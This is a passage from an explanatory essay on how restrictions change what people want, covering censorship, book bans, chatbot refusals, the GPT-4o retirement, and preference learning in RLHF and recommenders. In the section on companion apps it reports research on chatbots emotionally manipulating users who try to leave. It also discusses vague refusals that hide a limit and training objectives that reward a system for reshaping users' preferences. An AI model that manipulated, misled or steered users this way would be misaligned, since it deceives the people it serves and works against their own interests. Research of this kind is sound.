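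Chen and Yang studied people who had lived with censorship for years. They recruited about 1,800 students at two universities, set aside the 331 who already used tools to get round the censors, and gave a random two thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to such a tool. Only 55 per cent of the students given just the subscription activated it, whereas 86 per cent of students who won a free account with a video service activated that within a week. Even the students who used the tool regularly spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites.

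Some students also received encouragement for four months. Newsletters about foreign news sites had little effect, but quizzes that paid $2.50 for an answer found on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* had more. Students kept reading after the payments stopped, and the average across everyone with both access and encouragement was 3.4 minutes a week. About 23 per cent of this group later paid to renew their subscriptions. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated what uncensored news was worth to them.

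The students' initial demand may have been low because most had little experience of the news, rather than because of sour grapes, in which they would have talked themselves out of wanting it. Their interest grew once they tried it. Many people in free countries never read foreign newspapers either, and the experiment had no comparison group that had grown up without censorship, so it can't show that censorship caused the students' lack of interest.

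One episode during the experiment comes closer to forbidden fruit. In April 2016, China blocked *The Economist* after it had criticized the country's leaders. Students who noticed the block spent significantly more time reading the magazine. But those who noticed may have been the keenest readers. They also learned from the block that the magazine contained something the government wanted to hide, which is a good reason to read it even without any resentment.

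Sudden loss and long absence may therefore have different effects. A sudden block interrupts a habit and removes a freedom that people know they had. Someone who has never read a foreign news site has no habit to interrupt and may feel that nothing has been taken away. Brehm's theory predicts more reactance to the sudden block, but habit alone would also lead people to try harder to regain access. Researchers could separate the two explanations by studying a block on a site that people knew they could visit but seldom did. Nora's brother was in a similar position, because he had preferred the pool until the fence went up.

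Some of the difference between the two cases may come from what the government blocked rather than how suddenly it did so. People use Instagram to keep in touch with friends, and no Chinese site was an obvious replacement, whereas a student who can't read the *New York Times* still has domestic news.

### Banned books

School districts and local libraries usually decide American book bans, so most readers can still get the book. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) used this to study how bans affect readers elsewhere. It compared library circulation of the 25 most frequently banned titles with that of 349 other books that had circulated about as much before the bans, using data from 38 states for January 2021 to June 2022.

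In the six months after a title's first ban, its circulation rose by 12 per cent relative to the other books, and by about 11 per cent in states without bans. The increase came entirely from books by less experienced authors and was concentrated among titles that got a lot of attention on Twitter. The researchers found no significant effect for the other 443 banned books in the data.

These results fit publicity much better than reactance. Readers in states without bans have not lost access to the books, though they may be angry on other people's behalf. If anger at censorship were the main cause, famous authors should also benefit. Publicity from a ban should mostly help unknown writers, because people have already heard of the famous ones. In Seattle, children's borrowing of the banned titles rose by about a fifth after bans in other states, mainly among children who had not recently borrowed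 books about race or gender.

The study can't show what happened where the bans were in force, because the data did not separate individual libraries. The results are missing pupils whose own school removed a book, the readers who most resemble Nora's brother.

Other research found much smaller effects. *Book bans in political context* (Goncalves, Langrock and colleagues, 2024) examines bans in the 2021–2022 school year. The researchers found little effect on sales or Google searches, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children's Literature Featuring Diverse Characters*. Most of the books had not been very popular before the bans, according to the University of Colorado Boulder. The two sets of findings are compatible, since a few notorious titles can gain readers while hundreds of others go unnoticed.

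### Why use is a poor measure of value

Publicity can raise demand enormously. *Inhibition of Publication and Its Results*, an 1877 journal note, reports that a book's sales rose from 500 copies to 125,000 after the authorities in England prosecuted it. If most of the new buyers had never heard of the book before, the prosecution can't have made them value it more than they already did.

A ban can increase demand for a book just by making more people aware of it. Suppose 50 of a library's members have heard of a novel and a fifth of them borrow it, which makes 10 loans. News of a ban then brings the novel to the attention of 200 members, and a fifth of them borrow it. Loans have quadrupled to 40, but people who know about the book are no keener on it than before.

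This kind of attention can also fade quickly. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) describes what happened when Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks, stopped protecting the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in September 2022. Worldwide search interest in the forum rose sevenfold, and traffic to its main addresses doubled the next day. The surge lasted only a few days, which suggests that many visitors were curious about the news and had not come to like the forum itself.

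People can also use something less while wanting it more. Some of those who left Instagram after the block may have missed it badly but not known how to install a VPN. Researchers who measured desire by counting users would wrongly treat them as having lost interest.

Ratings from people who already knew the banned item would be better evidence of whether a ban makes people like it more. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found that banned books' average ratings on Goodreads, a site for readers' reviews, rose relative to those of other books. But the mix of reviewers may also have changed. More reviews mentioned the bans, and a reader may give a banned book five stars to oppose censorship rather than because they like the book.

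### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. Only the companies face penalties, not children or their parents. Like the Instagram block, the law took away something many teenagers used every day, but it also applies to younger children who had never had an account.

The number of closed accounts measures how platforms have carried out the law, not whether teenagers want social media more or less. A 14-year-old who lies about her age to stay on a platform may want to keep talking to her friends. If she downloads another app instead, she may not like it any more than she did before, and if she gets a VPN, she may use it for other things.

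A loss of interest is just as hard to interpret. Unlike phosphate detergent, which washes equally well however many people have stopped using it, a social network is less useful to a teenager once her friends have gone. If she says after a few months that she no longer misses it, her opinion may reflect this real change in the platform rather than sour grapes. One way to check would be to ask how much she would want an account if all her friends had theirs back.

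To detect a forbidden-fruit effect, researchers would need to compare how much Australian teenagers wanted social media before and after the law with the same ratings from teenagers of the same age in a country without such a law. They should also separate those who lost an account from those who never had one. If only those who lost an account came to want social media more, reactance would be a plausible explanation, but so would habit. If those who never had an account also came to want one more, curiosity or publicity would be more likely.

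The law could also help test the finality hypothesis because, unusually, it stops applying to each child on a known date. A 15-year-old may have only a few months to wait, while an 11-year-old has years. If hope of access sustains desire, children should want an account more as their sixteenth birthday approaches. But older teenagers also generally have more friends online, so researchers would again need to compare them with children of the same ages elsewhere. They could then ask the same teenagers again at 17, when anyone who had wanted an account only because it was forbidden should have lost interest.

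## How users respond when AI systems refuse, withdraw or gate options

Companies that run AI chatbots also limit what people can choose. A chatbot may refuse a request, and the company may withdraw a model (the trained program that produces the answers) or gate it, opening it only to some people or on some condition. Users often protest, and someone may resent a refusal without wanting the answer any more than before, which makes these protests easy to mistake for forbidden fruit. Nora's neighbour, similarly, signed a petition about a lake he had no wish to swim in.

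### Refused requests

The wording of a refusal strongly affects how people react to it. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared several ways for a chatbot to refuse requests, first those beyond its technical abilities and then those that policy ruled out. Participants found a brief denial with no reason especially frustrating, and they generally liked denials that diverted them to something else.

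In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 Americans requests to put to a chatbot and a motive for each. A participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a light-hearted book, or as someone who wanted to offend people with them. The chatbot gave one of five responses: a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related help, or "partial compliance", a vague, general reply that never mentions refusing.

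People preferred a full answer whether their assigned motive was innocent or malicious. Flat refusals got the worst ratings. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did.

Partial compliance may do better because it contains some information. But people may also fail to notice that they have run into a limit. The researchers say it creates "an illusion of compliance", and people don't feel reactance about a freedom they think they still have. This would fit the finding by Laurin, Kay and colleagues that people resisted a policy only when they paid full attention to how restrictive it was. A user who later discovered that the vagueness was deliberate might be angrier than one who got a plain refusal. The experiment couldn't test this, because each exchange ended after a single reply.

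Explaining a refusal can also make users less dissatisfied, at least when refusals are rare. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans a chatbot's responses to 18 questions about topics such as health, law and finance. Some responses were true, some were false, and in most groups either two or four were refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2. Giving a short reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised the score to 1.9 when refusals were rare. When refusals were more frequent, the score rose only to 1.4, an increase that could have been due to chance. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones.

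The same experiment partly tests whether people value a chatbot's answers more when it sometimes refuses to give them. Participants found these answers no more accurate or satisfying than those of a chatbot that never refused. However, the chatbot said that it was unable to answer, not that it was unwilling, so its refusals may not have made it seem choosy.

In all three studies, researchers asked people what they thought of the chatbot's response, which doesn't show how much they wanted what it withheld. For example, Zheng and colleagues measured frustration, which they defined as feeling blocked, disappointed or annoyed. Someone can feel all of these about being refused a joke and soon forget about it. The participants also had little reason to want the answers, because the researchers had supplied the motives in one experiment and the questions in another.

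Zheng and colleagues nevertheless came close to repeating the experiment with the missing record. Their participants chose two topics from a list of five before making each pair of requests. If the researchers had asked them to rate all five topics before and after a refusal, they could have seen whether the refused topic gained appeal. They would also have needed a group with no choice of topic, as in that experiment.

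Other researchers have measured reactance to chatbots in its own right. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), participants imagine planning something inadvisable, such as ordering a salty meal against dietary advice, and a chatbot comments on the plan in one of three styles. But the chatbot can't stop anyone from ordering the meal, so the study belongs with the research on forceful health messages.

### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

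Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and many earn more the longer people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how these chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. They had a language model play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, saying goodbye after four exchanges. On five apps, an average of 37 per cent of the replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to hold the user. The sixth app, which focuses on wellbeing, used none.

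To test whether these tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
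| A pretence of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| A complaint that the user was leaving early | 43 | 1.0 |
| A plea that it existed only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The researchers found that curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after every tactic, though not why they stayed longer. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of these effects. Among 250 people who kept writing after one of the tactics, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite.

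De Freitas and colleagues attribute users' anger to reactance. If they are right, users are reacting to a threat to their freedom to leave, so a forbidden-fruit effect would make leaving more attractive. Staying to argue with a chatbot is not evidence that a user likes it.

Their last experiment gives some evidence that leaving did become more attractive. After reading a short exchange with an imaginary app, 1,137 people rated how likely they would be to stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the average was 74 when the companion pretended to grab the user's arm and 46 when it said a neutral farewell. Reactance could explain the difference, but people may also not want a companion that behaves like this, even if they feel free to leave.

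The evidence for reactance in the chat experiment has other weaknesses. The questionnaire asked people whether they had felt angry, aggravated or mad, but not whether they had felt less free. They answered it after the conversation, so some of the anger they remembered may have come from the argument rather than the reply that started it. The experimenters had also told them when to say goodbye, so they had not really chosen to leave at that moment.

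The hint about one more thing is closer to scarcity marketing, because it draws attention to something the user can't have yet. It worked again in a separate experiment with 1,160 people, raising average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale. But people who saw the hint didn't expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation more than those who got a neutral farewell. Both groups averaged about 57.

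This tactic also harmed the company least. People who read the hint were no more inclined to quit the app than those who read the neutral farewell, although they found the hint more manipulative. An influence can therefore work, at least for a minute and a half, even when it is fairly obvious.

### The removal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in its chatbot ChatGPT and removed the previous one, GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February.

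Some users had treated GPT-4o as a friend, and others had built their work around it. Suppose one of them would have rated it 8 out of 10 the day before its removal. She might want it back for several reasons, only one of which is counteradaptive.

| Why she wants it back | Her score for GPT-4o afterwards | What would help to identify this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prior attachment | Still 8 | She valued this particular companion before the removal |
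| Lost function | Still 8 | A replacement that did the same job would satisfy her |
| Grief | Still 8 | The ending distresses her, even if the replacement is useful |
| Value added by the removal | 10 | The rise would not have happened without the limit |

Nobody can tell from her complaint alone which row applies to her, because she might write that she misses GPT-4o terribly in any of these cases. More than one row can also apply. Identifying the last one would require a score from before the removal, which can't come from posts under a hashtag that protesters adopted after losing the model.

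*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts about the loss of GPT-4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for practical purposes. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another said that losing the model without notice was a huge blow to a creative business. Other users complained about losing the choice itself, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

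Lai also tested whether posts that complained about lost choice were more likely to use a particular kind of protest language. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28 per cent also used the language of rights, compared with 15 per cent of other posts. The two groups did not differ significantly in their use of the language of grief or betrayal. The association with rights came mainly from 31 posts containing words such as "forced" or "imposed", just over half of which used the language of rights.

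That pattern supports the distinction between wanting an option and wanting not to be subject to someone else's will. If losing the choice had made people miss their companions more, those posts might also have expressed more grief. But the test is weak. It relied on word lists, and someone who writes that a company has forced a change on her is likely to write about her rights anyway. The posts also came from only 381 accounts.

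Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covered a longer period, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used a smaller model from the same family, GPT-4o mini, to sort them. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and each could count towards two categories:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
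| Style and quality of its responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% |

Most of these reasons fit attachment or lost function, and the third and fifth are largely objections to how the company behaved. A third of the posts about users' rights gave no other reason, and the people who wrote those may have been in much the same position as Nora's neighbour.

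None of the categories describes wanting GPT-4o more because it had been withdrawn. But this is weak evidence against a forbidden-fruit effect, because people rarely report one. In the first version of the example, Nora's brother said that no other water was as good. A user affected in the same way would presumably say that no other model was as warm, and Wu would have counted this as a comment about style.

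Many protesters called the newer models cold, robotic or soulless. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), no published study had tested such claims. It compared successive GPT models using a clinical assessment and did not find a difference in empathy. If the newer models were just as empathetic, some users may have judged them more harshly because the company had imposed them, much as the women in Miami thought poorly of the detergents they had to switch to.

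There are simpler explanations, however. A model can score well on a clinical measure of empathy and still sound different from the one a person is used to. Users can also be right about other faults. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a person who found that the new version struggled with reasoning and wished the old one "were still available as a choice".

A blind comparison would help show why former users of GPT-4o still want it. Researchers could let them chat with GPT-4o and its replacement without knowing which was which, then repeat the test with the names showing. If the users preferred GPT-4o in both tests, they would have lost something they could recognize in its responses. If they preferred it only when they saw its name, the cause could be attachment to the model or its removal. To tell these apart, researchers would also need to test a second group that still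 had access to GPT-4o.

The timing of the protests is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the finality hypothesis. The final retirement in February should have been easier to accept than the sudden removal in August, yet Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement and stayed high for some time before declining. But the protesters had already got GPT-4o back once, so they had good reason to think they could do it again. They may have posted less later because they had accepted the loss, given up or gone elsewhere.

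### Replika and Character.AI

Replika is a companion app whose paying users could engage in erotic role play with their chatbots. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. In response, the company removed the feature worldwide. Chatbots that used to reciprocate now suggested changing the subject. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February restore their old chatbots.

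*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examines the reaction in 12,793 Reddit posts. After the change, negative posts on the Replika forums rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive posts from about 24 to 60. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, but had barely changed over the same weeks of the previous year. Sadness, fear and surprise became more common than joy.

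This is much better evidence than the GPT-4o posts, because the researchers had a record from before the removal and a comparison year. It is good evidence of distress, but it doesn't show that people valued erotic role play more than they had in January, because the classifier recorded each post's mood, not how much the writer wanted the feature.

Two surveys by the same team help to distinguish mourning an AI companion from missing what it does. In the first, 101 Replika users felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. In the second, 120 users imagined losing various things for ever. On average, they rated their expected disappointment at 75 out of 100 for both their Replika and their favourite app. But they expected to mourn their Replika more than the app or anything else on the list except a pet.

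People can therefore react intensely to a withdrawal even if it didn't make them value the thing more. These users already valued their companions highly and knew they would mourn them. However, some of them had probably lived through the events of 2023, which may have made them fonder of the companions they had nearly lost.

*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) suggests that users experience an update as a loss and want to reverse it only when it changes so many of the features by which they recognize a companion that they no longer see it as the same one. On this account, users want the old companion back because it is gone, and they should want it back even if an accident caused the change. Reactance would make the desire stronger if the company had made the change on purpose.

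Replika's partial restoration would have allowed a useful test of reactance by comparing people who joined before February 2023, who had lost a feature and could recover it, with people who joined later and had never had it. De Freitas and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because the Reddit posts they studied came from January and February, before the restoration.

Character.AI, whose users talk to millions of invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat rather than remove the feature for everyone. The announcement followed the suicide of a 14-year-old user and subsequent legal pressure. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) gives the ban's starting date as 25 November.

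Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, collected 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had classified as likely to be from teenagers. Some posters accepted limits on sexual material but objected to losing everything else. One said an app had helped their mental health, but they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Another wanted a familiar character back, with its usual wording, emojis and excited punctuation.

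The first complaint is about a lost function and the second is about attachment. A teenager who says an app used to help is describing its value before the limit. She may be overestimating that value now, but her post can't show whether she is. Her age is also uncertain, because a model guessed it.

The clearest finding across platforms is that users become distressed when they lose an AI companion or some of its features. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 changes to AI companions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including shutdowns, lost features and new age limits. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings increased immediately in the platforms' Reddit communities. The increases were generally larger when a change cut off more of what users relied on to keep the relationship going.

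That last result is roughly what we would expect from attachment and lost function. The average increase is less informative than it looks, because Do and colleagues included only changes that had provoked a documented negative reaction or ended access to the companion altogether. Their sample therefore contains few changes that users took calmly.

Warning people in advance may make losing an AI system less painful. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss at the end of an AI interaction if they knew it was coming, especially if they were strongly attached. This would be a reason to give notice even if it also gave people time to organize a protest, as OpenAI's two weeks' notice did in February 2026.

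### Access for some people only

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users in August 2025. By late September, ChatGPT could also switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked, as the head of ChatGPT confirmed. Users could still select GPT-4o, but those who had chosen it for emotional conversations could no longer count on getting it.

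When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2026, it kept some versions available to software developers. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) lists two versions from 2024 for which OpenAI had announced no retirement date by late July. These were not quite what the protesters missed because, as Wu points out, OpenAI had not preserved the later version that people had been using in ChatGPT.

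Wu's data can't confirm that a gate like this makes GPT-4o more desirable, though it might, since it reminds people without access that the model still exists and that somebody is using it. Only 2.3 per cent of the posts were mainly about alternatives, a category that included older versions and developers' access as well as rival products. Most protesters may not have wanted a different version, or people who had found an alternative may have stopped posting under the hashtag.

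A gate can also reduce use without changing how much people like what is behind it. Namvarpour and colleagues collected a post from a user who left a platform after it put them in a restricted mode and asked them to verify their face. The user worried about hacking and losing their anonymity. An adult might leave for the same reasons and still miss the conversations, so the company would be wrong to assume they had lost interest.

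A long waiting list can make desire for an AI model look stronger than it is. Suppose a company opens a new model to 500 selected organizations and invites everyone else to sign up. Joining is free, so the list will include people who are merely curious. It will also include people who take the restriction as a sign of quality, especially if the company says it is limiting access because the model is unusually powerful.

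A rush of customers at a launch does not show that scarcity has worked. Wu cites an estimate that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose by 22 per cent on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024. People will pay for a new product they expect to be good, so a company that also had a waiting list that week could easily have credited the list with sales it would have made anyway.

To measure how much the gate itself adds to demand, the company could show two groups the same demonstration of the model. It would tell one group that anyone could start using the model today, and the other that only some people could because the company was short of computers. A shortage of computers is weak evidence of quality, though people might take it as a sign that the model is popular. People in each group would then state the most they would pay for a month's access. If the second group offered more, the company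 would have evidence that the gate had raised demand. It should then admit everyone and ask again a month later, since some of the extra value might disappear once nobody has to wait.

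## What an AI system can infer from preferences its own limits have shaped

A company that restricts access to a model can run an experiment to find out whether the restriction has raised demand. A system that learns from its users has a harder problem, because its own limits affect the evidence it learns from. Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Systems can also learn from requests, clicks and ratings. All of this evidence may change after a chatbot refuses a request or its maker withdraws a feature, even if the feature would be just as useful as before.

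*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so someone who keeps asking for a thing may not have wanted it from the start. Mistaking such requests for independent preferences can also lead to further errors through training. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that when a system's recommendations contaminate its future training data, its users become more alike and it serves them less well.

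### A feature and its substitute

Tess uses an AI assistant that remembers her earlier conversations. She gives this memory 4 points out of 10, and 3 to a notes page that she has to fill in herself. If the company removes the memory and leaves her the notes page, she loses 1 point.

The company then asks her to rate both again. The scores below are invented, but they follow the pattern that Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons found for uncertain and certain limits.

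| What the company has told Tess | Memory | Notes page | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since the memory is still on | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| The memory is off while we review it | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| The memory is off for good | 4 | 5 | −1 |

Suppose restoring the memory would cost the company the equivalent of 2 points per user. That is too much to spend to undo a loss of 1, but the company would spend it if it believed the loss was 4. If it believed the last row, it would conclude that it had done Tess a favour and might look for other features to remove.

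The example assumes that 4 and 3 are the right scores, but Tess might rate the notes page 5 because she has found out how useful it is. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a provider who controls what customers try and can help or hinder their learning. In the model, customers learn most about their tastes by trying one good at a time. They learn nothing from some bundles, which lets the provider keep selling to people who are mistaken about their tastes. To check whether learning explains Tess's rating, the company could ask some users who still have the memory to rely on the notes page for a week. If they also raise their rating to 5, experience is a better explanation than the loss of the memory.

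How often people use or request something doesn't reliably show how much they like it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that 23.0 per cent of participants came to want an AI companion more, as measured by their distress at separation, while liking it less. A system that learned from their requests would give them more of the companion's company even though they enjoyed it less than before.

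Use of the notes page is ambiguous too. In the choice model of *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026), an option that people can see but can't have, such as subscription-only content, can draw their attention to a related option they can have. A greyed-out memory button might remind Tess of the notes page, and she might then use the page more without liking it any better.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that watching people's choices is sometimes not enough, however long one watches. In their model, a user chooses repeatedly between options that each succeed with some probability, and an observer sees the choices but not the results. Suppose the memory helps Tess 40 per cent of the time and the notes page 30 per cent, but she mistakes half of all failures for successes. She will behave exactly like an unbiased user with the same initial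 beliefs for whom the two options help 70 and 65 per cent of the time.

An observer can detect some biases by intervening. Suppose the more a user trusts an option, the more readily she ignores its bad results. If the observer makes that option fail many times in a row, she will probably keep choosing it, whereas an unbiased user would give up on it. But the test can fail if the bias doesn't depend on what she believes, and it requires giving people bad results on purpose.

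The proof covers users who misjudge results, not users who react to limits, but the company has a similar problem with Tess. If it sees only that she keeps asking for the memory, it can't tell whether she always valued it at 7. To find out, it would have to change the limit, or what it says about the limit, and see how she responds.

### Ratings from before, during or after the limit

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting, before deployment, how a recommender would change its users' preferences. They compare the predicted change with "safe shifts", which they trust not to be especially harmful. One candidate is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random, which they use to approximate having no recommender.

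Their proposed objective scores each item a user chooses against three sets of preferences: her current ones, her initial ones and the ones she would have had with random recommendations. They tested it on simulated users, in a setting they designed so that a recommender could gain by manipulating users. When they trained the system on this objective instead of on engagement alone, engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, but the score of the same choices by users' initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21.

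Suppose that, for Tess, the counterpart of random recommendations is leaving the memory on, which would have kept her ratings at 4 for the memory and 3 for the notes page. Leaving it on then scores 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. Withdrawing it for good scores 5 + 3 + 3 = 11, because only her current ratings favour the notes page. The objective correctly favours leaving the memory on, but by only one point. If her rating of the notes page had risen to 7, withdrawal would have won by 13 to 12. The objective is safer against forbidden fruit because it scores only what she uses, and she doesn't have the memory while she rates it 7.

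*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should satisfy. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if the system turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Scored by his preferences at the time, the first exposure is worth −100 and each later one 100. A system that maximizes the total score over three or more steps will therefore convert him.

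The table applies their eight objectives to Tess over ten weeks. Its assumptions are that the memory starts on, that "doing nothing" means leaving it on, and that her ratings change as soon as the company announces or lifts a limit.

| Objective | Ratings that count | Best policy by that measure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has each week | Withdraw the memory for good, which scores 50 against 40 for leaving it on |
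| Final reward | Those she has at the end, applied to every week | Leave it on for nine weeks, then withdraw it "for review", which scores 66 |
| Initial reward | Those from before any limit | Leave it on |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had if the system had done nothing | Leave it on |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has each week, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leave it on |
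| Myopic reward | Those for the current week only | Leave it on if her ratings change slowly, withdraw it for good if they change at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have, none of which may do worse than if the system did nothing | Leave it on |

Real-time reward encourages the system to produce sweet lemons. Final reward encourages it to produce forbidden fruit at the last minute, because Tess then looks back on nine weeks with the memory and gives each a 7. These two objectives matter most in practice, since Carroll and colleagues compare the first to how many recommender systems are trained and the second to standard RLHF, though both comparisons are simplified.

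The more cautious objectives do well here partly because the memory was on at the start. If someone had already withdrawn it for review, doing nothing would mean leaving it off. Restoring it would lower Tess's rating from 7 to 4, a change that constrained real-time reward forbids. ParetoUD would also leave the memory off, because Tess could come to rate the notes page 5 and the memory 4, and by those ratings restoring it would make her worse off. Rules meant to prevent harmful influence can therefore protect a limit simply because it was already in place.

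Initial reward instead ignores what Tess learns. If she learned from experience that the notes page suited her better, a system that followed her old ratings would keep steering her back to the memory. A designer could avoid this with a privileged reward that counts learning but ignores the effects of limits. The designer would then have to decide which influences are irrelevant. Elster could not settle that question, though Colburn's test might help. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

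Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, suggest asking people for feedback after they have seen the consequences of an AI system's advice. They trained one shopping chatbot on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after a simulated outcome, using a language model in place of human raters. They then tested both chatbots on 200 people. Users of the first chatbot rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average straight away, but only 2.65 once they knew whether their purchase met their needs. The second chatbot's average hardly changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, and its regret rate was 23 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the first.

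Waiting should help with forbidden fruit if Tess gets the memory back, because she will then rate it 4. It should also help if the company exaggerated what the notes page could do. But waiting makes sweet lemons harder to detect, because it gives Tess more time to talk herself into liking the notes page. Liang and colleagues correct people's predictions about outcomes and take their underlying preferences as fixed.

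A similar assumption limits *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies how to infer what someone wants while she is still learning how to get it, and proves that this is possible in some settings and impossible in others. Its approach suits a user whose early choices are clumsy. But if Tess switches to the notes page because the company has told her the memory is permanently gone, a system built on this assumption could mistake her adaptation for progress in learning to get what she wants.

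Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose five constraints on how a system may change people, instead of choosing the preferences they have at one moment. Two of the constraints are that a person's wants, goals and values not conflict too much, and that she endorse the course of events in hindsight. Sweet lemons would easily satisfy both. Tess may well meet them, since she is content with the notes page.

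Another constraint limits how far and how fast the system may shift her preferences compared with a baseline. This could catch her 3-point rise for the memory and her 2-point rise for the notes page, but it has the same problem as before if the baseline already includes the limit. The fourth constraint forbids the system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate. This rules out falsely calling a limit final, but not making a true statement that has the same effect on her ratings.

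Under the last constraint, a system that is unsure what someone wants should keep her options open. That favours provisional limits, the kind that raised Tess's rating of the memory to 7. Open options could also make Tess less satisfied with the notes page, as Gilbert and Ebert's students were with prints they could exchange. The more respectful policy may be worth that loss of satisfaction, but it would look worse if judged by her satisfaction ratings.

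*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) also distinguishes satisfying a preference the system has induced from helping someone flourish. It looks for informed commitments that people endorse on reflection and can revise. By this standard, Tess's fondness for the notes page would count for more if she knew why the memory had gone and could try the memory again.

### What a company can do

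The company could ask users to rate the memory before it decides to withdraw it. These ratings come closest to the 4 and 3 in the example, if users have tried both options. But a sudden survey about one feature is a hint that something will happen to it, and people can start to resist or rationalize a limit before it takes effect, so the company should routinely collect ratings of many features. Even routine ratings aren't perfectly neutral, because asking people about their preferences helps to shape those preferences, as Kanwal and Tran observe. Users who join after the withdrawal will also have no earlier rating.

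Ratings also change when nobody has imposed a limit. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. On average, participants changed their answers to the same question 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. The company would therefore need a comparison group of users who keep the memory feature. Suppose the average rating rises from 4 to 7 in a month among users who lost the feature, and from 4 to 4.5 among those who kept it. The limit then accounts for about 2.5 points of the increase. The drawback is that some users lose a feature that others keep, and they may resent the unequal treatment more than the loss itself.

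Comparing ratings before and after access returns is a good way to detect forbidden fruit. If the company restores the memory to a random sample of users and their ratings fall from 7 to 4, the limit was probably inflating them. But the users who cared most may already have left, and the effect may persist for a while after the limit ends. The company also can't tell people they might get the memory back without making the limit seem negotiable. If it tells them nothing, it must not have already said the withdrawal was final. The company can't use this method for a feature that is dangerous or no longer exists.

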